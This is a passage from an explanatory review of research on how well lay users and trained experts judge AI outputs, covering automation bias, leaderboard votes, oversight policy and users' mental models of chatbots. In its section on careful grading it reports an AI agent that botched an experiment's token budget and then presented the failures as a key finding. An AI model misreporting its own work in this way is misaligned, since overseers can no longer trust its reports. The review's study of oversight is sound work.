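The size of the shift may be more informative than the two groups' final agreement. Fine-tuning raised the AI's share of the experts' votes by about 45 percentage points, but its share of the lay judges' votes by only about 13. A developer who had asked only lay judges would have seen a modest improvement and might never have learned that the earlier version put off nearly everyone with literary training.

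*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) suggests that lay readers and experts attend to different things when they judge a story. It found two types of reader. The first, mostly lay people, gave more weight to readability, varied vocabulary and sentence complexity. The second, mostly experts, cared more about how a story developed its themes, its expressive style and its emotional arc. A reader who enjoys a story that a novelist finds thin isn't wrong, although the novelist may be better at explaining why it is thin.

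Users and experts can agree closely about code, provided that they can run it. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes a platform where people run programs written by two models and vote on which is better. Two programmers with more than five years' experience later re-judged 470 of these comparisons without seeing the original votes. One agreed with the original voter 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%. The programmers agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with the original voters.

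People can see whether a program works by running it, even if they cannot read the code. That probably explains some of the agreement, although the original voters may have included many programmers. The comparison also measures preference rather than correctness. The experts had ten minutes for each vote, so they too could have missed defects that cause no visible failure, like those Dissanayake's participants overlooked.

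### Public votes and expert votes

The largest collection of user judgements comes from Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, a tie or "both are bad". The site turns the votes into a public ranking.

These votes reflect presentation as well as substance. The software developer Simon Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better. In April 2025 LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 it entered was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

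Longer answers probably sway experts too. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists compared an AI's answer of about 290 words with a human's answer of about 55. They gave the AI's answer a median score of 5 for comprehensiveness and the human's a 2, and also rated the AI's answer higher for accuracy. The study used only one answer from each source, so it can't show how much of the difference in scores was due to length.

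Voters' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models whose versions had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

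Chen and colleagues found the rise even when they followed the same voter judging the same pair. Harder prompts did not explain it, as far as they could measure prompt difficulty. The better model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat in 2024. People had become harder to satisfy, probably because they were used to better AI, but they still preferred the same answers.

This is criteria drift over months instead of minutes. If users rated an answer in 2023 and experts rated it in 2024, the experts could look stricter only because they rated it later. Choosing between two answers is less vulnerable to this drift than scoring an answer out of five or judging it "acceptable".

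In November 2025, LMArena introduced a ranking that draws only on the hardest prompts from expert users. Its *Studying the Frontier* compares this expert ranking with the general one for 139 models, after a statistical adjustment for style. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were effectively tied in the general ranking, at 1460 and 1465, but scored 1545 and 1440 in the expert ranking. Under the usual formula for such scores, a gap of 105 points means that Opus 4.5 should win about 65% of the votes between the two that are not ties.

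LMArena attributes the wider gap to experts' higher standards, but the experts also asked different questions. One model may be better at hard problems, in which case lay voters might have preferred it too if they had seen the same answers.

In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 100,000 side-by-side votes from the AI company Scale. They found that a voter's profession affected which models they preferred, even after allowing for style and broad topic. On coding tasks, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models more highly than other users did. But these data have the same weakness, because each person judged answers to their own prompt, and experts tend to ask harder questions within their field. Among medical professionals, 61.2% of the prompts about their own subject were highly difficult. The finding is good evidence that a single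 public ranking will not suit every profession, but much weaker evidence that experts would judge a given answer differently from other users.

### Whose judgement should count?

When users and experts disagree about a fact, the expert's judgement is the better standard. A user's approval doesn't change whether a student divided instead of subtracting or whether a diet is harmful. Experts can be wrong too, as the effect of the AI label on Shekar's physicians suggests. The remedy is to hide the source or check the evidence rather than count how many lay readers found the answer convincing.

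Users know more than experts about their own needs. A dietitian can judge whether a meal plan would help control someone's blood sugar, but has to ask whether that person can afford it. The oncologists in Bai's study could not overrule a patient who felt that a reply had ignored the question. Users are less reliable judges of whether they have understood something. Shekar's readers gave even the low-accuracy answers high marks for clarity, and a person can follow every sentence of a bad answer. Asking people to use an explanation would be a better test of whether it works than asking whether it was clear.

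Many disagreements mix facts with preferences. One way to separate them is to tell the user what the expert knows and see whether they change their mind. If someone asks for a ketogenic diet but drops the idea after learning of a health risk, they were missing a fact. If they understand the risk and still want the diet because they find it easier to keep to, their priorities differ from the dietitian's.

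The mathematics requests in the study by Szymanski and colleagues are another mixed case. One teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, while a lay user wanted the AI to walk the student through the solution from the beginning. Teachers can better judge which approach helps students learn. But a student who only wants to finish the homework may prefer the full solution, even after hearing that they will learn less from it.

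A vote for the better answer records none of these distinctions, so evaluators can cast the same votes and still disagree about which answers contain errors. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about medicines. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each judged 70 pairs of answers and preferred the physician's at least 97% of the time. Their agreement on which answer was better was 0.94, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but their agreement on which answers contained factual errors was only 0.49. The beginner found errors in 46% of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%.

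## How reliable are trained experts as overseers?

Researchers usually measure users against experts, which treats the experts' verdicts as correct. But experts also make mistakes, and they make more when an AI has just given them a wrong answer.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in clinicians who use advisory software, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. People with this bias follow the machine's advice even though they may know enough to answer correctly alone.

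*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of doctors who should have been fairly hard to mislead. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, according to NEJM Clinician's summary, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes.

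The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The flawed-advice group's leading diagnoses were also less accurate, by 18.3 points. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't support AI-Rx's conclusion that this "isn't an education problem". No group worked without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

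Radiology offers better evidence about seniority because researchers can show the same images to people with different amounts of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

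| Experience of the reader | Mammograms rated correctly: right advice, then wrong advice | Scans rated unremarkable: no AI, then a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7%, 19.8% | 63.3%, 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3%, 24.8% | 60.0%, 46.7% |
| High | 82.3%, 45.5% | 63.3%, 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but even the most experienced mammogram readers misread more than half of the images when the advice was wrong. The very experienced aneurysm readers were not swayed at all, though that result is based on only 30 readings.

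Some apparent automation bias in junior staff may be a lack of skill. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared radiology residents at different stages of training. Misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant breast images, while the accuracy of residents who had finished a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same. But the early-stage residents assigned the correct category of suspicion to only 44% of malignant cases even when the AI was right, so they may have had little basis for rejecting its output when it was wrong.

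Another way to isolate the harm is to record people's answers before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) did this with radiographic images. Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback (9.6 among students). At these rates, the feedback would raise overall accuracy if the AI was right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students. That is a good reason to use the tool, but it doesn't make the participants good overseers of it, because incorrect feedback left them less accurate than they were on their own.

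*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals with the same result. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy below what they achieved without AI. According to the review, people also defer to the machine more when its output is harder to check. This is a problem for oversight because the outputs that are hardest to check are often the ones for which an organisation most wants an expert.

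Experts sometimes contradict the AI, and when several do so together they are usually right. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a tool on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones break easily. At least five radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76 of them. Most of the AI's errors in these cases were missed fractures. But the figure doesn't show what share of all the AI's errors the radiologists caught, because it leaves out every error that most of them accepted.

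### When a human makes the AI worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever performed better alone in each experiment, the people or the AI.

AI generally helped people. Combining the two improved performance when the people were already better than the AI at the task, but adding a person to an AI that was already better generally lowered its performance.

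An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 AI answers and flags 40% of the faulty ones (the hit rate) and 10% of the sound ones (the false alarm rate). The overseer then changes every flagged answer, correcting the faulty ones and spoiling the sound ones.

| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the AI alone | 700 | 850 |
| Faults the overseer corrects | 120 | 60 |
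| Sound answers the overseer spoils | 70 | 85 |
| Correct answers after review | 750 | 825 |

The overseer is equally skilled in both columns, but improves the weaker AI's answers and makes the stronger AI's answers worse. This is because the stronger AI gives fewer wrong answers for the overseer to correct and more right answers for the overseer to wrongly change.

Physicians who ignore good advice from an AI can also limit how well the two perform together. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), a randomised trial, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources.

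Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers and found the same pattern. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Only 171 of the results allow the comparison with the better of the two, because most experiments had no condition in which the AI worked alone. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each of three stages.

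Combinations of people and AI did better when the two divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. If dividing the work did cause the improvement, that counts against the most common form of oversight, in which the AI does the whole task and a person approves the result.

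These averages are only indirect evidence about oversight. Many participants were crowd workers rather than experts, and the experiments measured task performance, not the share of serious errors that people caught.

### Should the law rely on human overseers?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. The policies rely on officials to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argued that experiments had mostly found that people can't do this reliably.

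Green thought the oversight policies could do harm as well as fail. A government can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who has the final say, and front-line staff then take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. He wanted to shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead.

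Gaube and colleagues cite Green's point that oversight may sometimes be beyond human ability, and they warn of arrangements that make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. But they treat these failures mainly as design problems, which organisations can reduce with suitable staff, enough time, better interfaces and clear responsibilities.

They also distinguish three things an overseer might achieve, in increasing order of difficulty. In a handover, the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the AI together outperform either alone. The meta-analyses show that synergy is rare, but oversight can reduce harm without it, as when a pilot lands the plane after the autopilot fails.

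Another reply is that averages count every error equally. In the example above, the overseer of the stronger AI corrects 60 wrong answers and spoils 85 correct ones. If the 60 are missed cancers and the 85 lead to unnecessary follow-up scans, a hospital may reasonably want to keep the overseer. This defence works only if experts catch the serious errors, and whether people notice an error may depend more on how familiar the topic is than on how serious the error is. For example, the lay participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey were best at spotting bad advice about heartburn.

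These replies describe conditions under which oversight could work, but an agency would still have to meet Green's burden of proof by showing that its own overseers satisfy those conditions. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial had training and were free to reject the advice, but the errors still lowered their scores. An agency could test its staff by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many they catch. The results would be more convincing evidence of reliable oversight than a job description.

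Green's argument also applies less strongly to evaluators who test a system before release. He was writing about officials who must decide a case after seeing the algorithm's recommendation. A tester can judge a case before seeing the system's answer and can repeat the test.

### How far experts agree with one another

If two experts often disagree about an output, a user who disagrees with one of them is not necessarily wrong. Experts find it hardest to agree when nobody can look up the right answer, as with research proposals.

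In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each question's proposals individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared one pair's preferences with the other's, so two people could not raise the measured agreement merely by persuading each other.

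| Preferences compared | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, when the researcher felt strongly confident | 68% |
| The 92 comparisons in the final test, after further filtering | 77% |

Before discussion, one expert's preference between two proposals predicted another's little better than a coin toss would. Some disagreements were about substance, such as whether a technique would work. Others arose because someone had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily fix.

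The 77% agreement estimate applies to unusually clear cases, because Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The estimate also assumes that a different person scores each proposal, so it includes differences in how generously people mark. Agreement was 83% on the 50 comparisons where another researcher had scored both proposals. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time.

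A user who agreed with these labels 70% of the time would therefore be close to expert level. Scoring users against a single expert's opinion can easily make such a user look 30 points worse than an expert.

High agreement among experts can also be misleading. In the fracture study, agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used the AI, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The AI may have caused part of this rise by helping them all see real fractures. But people who follow the same machine will also agree when it is wrong. A hospital that wants a second opinion on an AI's finding learns more from a radiologist who has not yet seen that finding.

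### What careful grading reveals

Experts can do much better when they have a standard and enough time to apply it. The research group Epoch AI gave AI models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and building interactive data tools (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt per task and roughly the context a new employee would get. Graders then checked the work against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet.

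One failure from that round shows how expertise helps an overseer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too small a budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. That finding would have looked plausible to a reader who knew nothing about such experiments.

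In the second round, in November, graders gave different scores to two models that looked equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...?*, reports that OpenAI's model averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the graders found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the important findings. Benchmarks can miss weaknesses like these because they tend to measure what a computer can mark.

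Hand grading sometimes agrees with the index. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65% when graded by hand, and the index had also placed them close together, at 169 and 166. With so few tasks, one or two unusual results could change an average substantially. Epoch's staff were also judging whether AI could do their own jobs, so they knew the work deeply and may have had a reason to be demanding.

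### Do experts lose skill when AI does the work?

Experts who stop practising a task because an AI does it may lose the ability to check the AI's work. Many of the warnings about this are only opinions. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* cites viewpoint and survey papers for its concerns about trainees. Such papers can show that doctors are worried, but not that anyone's diagnoses have become worse.

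The best-known direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. They looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

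That is a large fall for experienced doctors over a short time. But the study compared different patients in different months, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. It also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were less attentive without the AI's prompts. Skill could take much longer to recover than attention, which might return within days.

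Most experiments are too short to show how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skill, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that their pooled results do not show this either.

The risk may be greater for trainees. The senior radiologists who resisted false findings probably gained much of their experience reading scans unaided. A trainee who always sees the AI's answer first may never develop the same independent judgement, in which case seniority would offer less protection in the next generation.

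### Which advantages remain

Experts still have the advantage of knowing the facts, although automation bias can keep them from using that knowledge. A dietitian who at first accepts a bad meal plan can still work out what is wrong with it on a second look, whereas a user without that knowledge could reread the plan many times and not see the problem.

Experts can also test methodically. They can decide what a good answer requires before reading one, hide the AI's verdict until they have reached their own, plant errors, and have a colleague repeat the work. These habits guard against the weaknesses of individual experts, but people don't automatically acquire them by learning a subject. Programmers who read code well, for example, still miss errors made by coding agents.

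An evaluator's time, pay and authority come from the job rather than the person. An appointed evaluator can spend an afternoon on an output that a user would approve in seconds, and is paid to find fault with it, while a user who did the same would lose an afternoon's work. An evaluator with real authority can also delay a release or send the work back. An employer can take these advantages away by giving a radiologist too many scans to read or by ignoring a tester's objections. It could also give some of them to users, who would then be better able to check an AI even without learning anything new about the subject.

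## Why do users misjudge what an AI system knows and does?

People don't have time to check everything a chatbot writes, so they look for mistakes where they expect them. These expectations come from their mental model, or working picture, of the system. A functional model covers what the system does, including which tasks it tends to get wrong, while a structural model covers how it works. Many drivers know that a car takes longer to stop on a wet road but couldn't explain how its brakes work. Functional knowledge like this is often enough to oversee a system, but a structural model helps in new situations.

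Datta and Dickerson (2023), in *Who's Thinking?*, give the example of the button at a pedestrian crossing. People press it because they think it brings the signal sooner, but in many cities it does nothing. The signal always changes eventually, so the button always seems to work, and people have no reason to give up their belief.

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting likely next words, so it can produce a convincing citation whether or not the cited article exists. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a supplement lowers blood pressure, and the answer cites an article with authors, journal and year. A user who knows how the model works will look for the article somewhere else. A user who thinks the chatbot looks answers up in a database will take the citation as strong evidence, because a database can't return a record it doesn't hold. They might check whether the article is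 recent but not whether it exists, which is the likelier problem. The two users may differ in this way even if they know equally little about blood pressure.

Many chatbots can now search the web, so users who think of them as databases are partly right. But the model still writes the answer, and it can link to a real page and misreport what is on it. To catch this, the user has to open the link and compare the page with the answer.

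Knowing where a system fails seems to help. *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (Holstein and Satzger, 2025) cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which people with an accurate understanding of an AI's errors worked better with it because they knew when to override it.

### What people believe about chatbots

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, and Punya Mishra reanalysed their data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Asked what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt, only 28% chose the correct answer, "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". Another 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database", 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human wrote each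 answer.

Random guessing among the four options would have been right 25% of the time. Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% correctly choosing word-guessing and 44% choosing the database. Frequent use does not seem to teach people how a chatbot works, perhaps because generated and retrieved answers look the same.

About half of the respondents (51%) knew that an AI "hallucination" means the system has made something up. The question partly tested vocabulary, since people can know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing the word. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the US, 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*).

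Kelley and colleagues also asked people, in an open question, whether they check the results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they did so at least sometimes. This figure probably overstates how much checking happens, because people can stop checking without noticing, as some of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees did. One person in the Kelley study never checked because AI tools "provide responses from existing data available on the web", and another trusted AI because they believed it had access to the entire internet. Both seem to have skipped the check because of a mistaken structural model.

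Others, about 11%, said they checked only results that seemed suspicious or absurd, or that contradicted what they already knew. This catches obvious errors, but an invented citation in the correct format doesn't look suspicious. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit may lead people to skip checking when an answer contains only errors that are hard to spot.

Trust is also fairly high on subjects where mistakes can have serious consequences. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 adults in December 2025 how much they trusted the accuracy of information from chatbots, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Between 63% and 70% trusted it at least somewhat on health, legal matters, elections, climate change and public services, compared with 38% on personal relationships. The sample was unusually familiar with chatbots. Nearly 93% had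 used one, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite.

Users can be right to place high trust in an AI system if it is reliable. To show that users misjudge a system, researchers have to compare which of its answers users believe are right with which ones are right.

### The calibration gap

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Researchers can use these probabilities to estimate how confident the model is in an answer, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could tell from the text alone which answers were likely to be right.

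The study's 301 participants, all from the US, each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. Some questions were multiple-choice, on academic and professional subjects, and others were trivia. Participants read the model's explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was correct. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations.

The participants' calibration was much worse than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated how often the models were right. However, the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Someone used to a chatbot doing better than that on everyday questions could easily overestimate its accuracy here.

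That explanation doesn't cover a second finding from Steyvers and colleagues, who also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants' scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only a little better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities held useful information about which answers to doubt, but the default explanations contained very little of it.

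In the second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the text gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Asking a chatbot to explain its answer may therefore make a user more confident in the answer without helping them judge whether it is correct.

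Participants responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings for which the two agreed. People became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing the right one.

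Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why models sound sure when their internal probabilities are low. First, developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Second, after a model has written an answer, it may produce whatever text best fits that answer, including a confident argument for it.

### From one good answer to the next

Many users also think of a chatbot as something like a clever person. In *Close encounters of the AI kind*, Rainie (2025) reports that 49% of 500 US users surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) thought the models they used were smarter than themselves. In Verasight's September 2025 survey of 353 US adults, *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, 37% said their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions and 47% said it did not.

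If someone solves a hard calculus problem, it is reasonable to trust them with simple sums, because people usually learn simple things first. Language models learn from large amounts of text and don't have to acquire skills in that order. A model's correct answer to a hard question is therefore weaker evidence that it can answer easier ones than a person's would be.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise in this way. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then could revise their estimate after seeing how a model had answered a different question. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers searched for pairs that would.

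Some of the resulting expectations were wrong. People who saw a model calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. The same model also tracked the positions of players in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording. It answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but failed to identify which of two actions was clearly wrong.

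A more capable model can do worse in use, because people choose what to ask it and may misjudge where it will fail. Vafa and colleagues describe one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. If users recognise the first model's limits and give it only arithmetic, it gets everything right. If they see the second model do some advanced mathematics and then give it equal numbers of questions of all three kinds, it gets a third of them wrong.

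Vafa and colleagues tested this with eight real models by comparing each model's answers with what people would have expected after seeing one other answer. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched these expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from zero to one. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for a very cautious user, GPT-4 came last.

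The evidence for that reversal is fairly thin. GPT-4 scored 0.379 in the cautious case, compared with 0.392 for the best model. The researchers could not ask people about every pair, so they used a small language model trained on the survey to predict people's expectations. All eight models are now old, and people who use AI every day see far more than one answer. The study is stronger evidence about how people generalise than about which current model is most likely to mislead them.

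### Misjudging oneself

Users also have to judge their own ability. One person in the survey by Kelley and colleagues said they might not double-check an answer if they knew enough about the subject to recognise accurate information. This rule is sensible for people who judge their own knowledge accurately.

In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who expected to answer more than half of the questions on a topic correctly were no better than others at judging the model's answers on it. With GPT-3.5, their AUC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for everyone else, a difference too small to be reliable. Participants rated their own knowledge, so this result doesn't show that real expertise is useless. When participants rejected the model's answer and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

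Working with an AI may make self-assessment harder. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), people who rely on external systems can mistake knowledge the system supplied for their own. The review also reports that instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially for novices. For example, a writer who struggles with an essay for an hour learns which paragraphs are weak, but misses those signs when an AI produces the essay in ten seconds.

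Users who overestimate themselves can also rely on AI too little. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) starts from the idea that less competent people may rely on themselves even when the AI would do better. The same overconfidence can lead other users to approve a bad answer that seems to fit what they know.

### How professional evaluators form expectations

A professional evaluator can ask many questions, vary them deliberately, look for known types of failure and record the results. Users mostly see answers to the questions they happened to need answered.

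Suppose a system gets 10% of its answers wrong and each user checks 20 of them. About 12% of users (0.9^20) would see no mistakes, and they might reasonably stop checking. One person told Kelley and colleagues that they had checked AI results at first but had become more trusting after long use. An evaluator who asked 500 questions would expect about 50 errors, enough to notice if most involved citations or long calculations.

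Users can also misjudge a chatbot because it can give different answers to the same question. Suppose it answers a question correctly 60% of the time. A user gets a wrong answer, adds "think like a professor" to the prompt and gets a right one. The second answer would be right 60% of the time even if the added words had no effect. *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024), a study of people analysing data with AI, warns that users can develop unreliable theories about prompting in this way. An evaluator would run each prompt 50 times and compare the results.

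Professional testing also has a weakness. Vafa and colleagues point out that a benchmark uses a fixed set of questions, and that many real tasks have no benchmark at all, such as answering clients' emails for a business owner. An evaluator may know a system's error rate on 500 exam questions very precisely and still not know how often it will offend a client. Records of what users ask and what went wrong would help evaluators choose better questions.

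### Three gaps between users and evaluators

Users may lack knowledge of the subject, an understanding of the system, or a way to test it. Each gap leads them to miss different errors.

| What the person lacks | Errors they are likely to miss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Plausible falsehoods and missing information | A meal plan that takes no account of kidney disease |
| Understanding of the system | Errors in details they assume the system looked up | A citation of an article that doesn't exist |
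| Method | Rare errors and patterns across many outputs | A tool that gives one group's essays slightly lower marks |

Kelley and colleagues refer to a 2023 news report about a lawyer who used ChatGPT and cited fake cases in court. Lawyers know how to look up a case, so this one probably didn't realise that a chatbot could invent one. In the grading study by Faas and colleagues, many of the psychologists and computer scientists knew their subjects but lacked a method for sampling.

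In the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, people learned something about the system from more honest wording, but they still lacked the subject knowledge to correct its answers.

Holstein and Satzger similarly distinguish between a person's mental models of the subject, of how the AI processes information, and of where the person's abilities complement the AI's. Their framework is conceptual and has not yet been tested by experiment, but it explains why giving everyone the same lesson about AI might disappoint. Explaining next-word prediction to a patient could lead them to check a citation, but it won't teach them that two drugs are dangerous together.

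### Do these findings add up?

Researchers use "mental model" to mean several things and measure them in different ways. *How do people think AI works?* used multiple-choice questions. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people went through the steps of booking a hotel with ChatGPT and Gemini, then drew where they thought their data went. They had a simpler picture of ChatGPT, which relied on another company's booking service, and trusted it more than Gemini. The study is useful for understanding privacy concerns, but it provides little evidence about whether the same people would notice a wrong answer.

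Knowledge tests have a similar limitation. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) includes a short quiz in which participants name, for example, the mechanism that models use to handle context. Someone can learn that the answer is "attention" and still not know when to distrust a citation. A user who thinks the model looks up answers in a database may have learned from experience to check every reference.

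The surveys therefore can't show how many missed errors result from mistaken beliefs about how chatbots work. A study would need to record both each person's beliefs and the errors that person missed. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) suggests asking people to predict what an AI will decide and interviewing them afterwards. This measures the functional model directly, and it would show whether a user with a wrong theory of how the system works still knows where it fails.

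Experts' mental models also go out of date. In February 2026, Saßmannshausen and Wagener warned in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* that AI was improving so quickly that fixed mental models would become obsolete. Yet their list of AI's weaknesses included a success rate below 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That figure came from 2024 models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview, which companies had since replaced with much stronger ones. An expert who relied on the list would have expected the newer models to fail at problems they could solve.

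Specialists and institutions can have misconceptions too. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) finds that informal, often partial theories of how these models work appear in scientific publishing and institutional guidance as well as among users. Someone who uses a new model every day may have a better idea of its current abilities than a specialist who last tested a model a year ago.

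Experts' advantage therefore depends more on whether they keep testing a system than on what they remember about it. An evaluator who saved last year's questions can rerun them on the new version and see which failures have disappeared and which are new. A user who stopped checking because the old version seemed reliable may not know that the company has replaced it.

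## What happens when user approval decides how a model is trained or released?

A user who accepts a wrong answer may harm only themselves. But companies also use people's judgments of AI outputs to train new models and decide which version to release, so a mistaken approval can affect the answers everyone else gets.

### How ratings become a training signal

A language model that has only learned to continue text is a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which was asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and an executive order. After further training, a model would just give the name.

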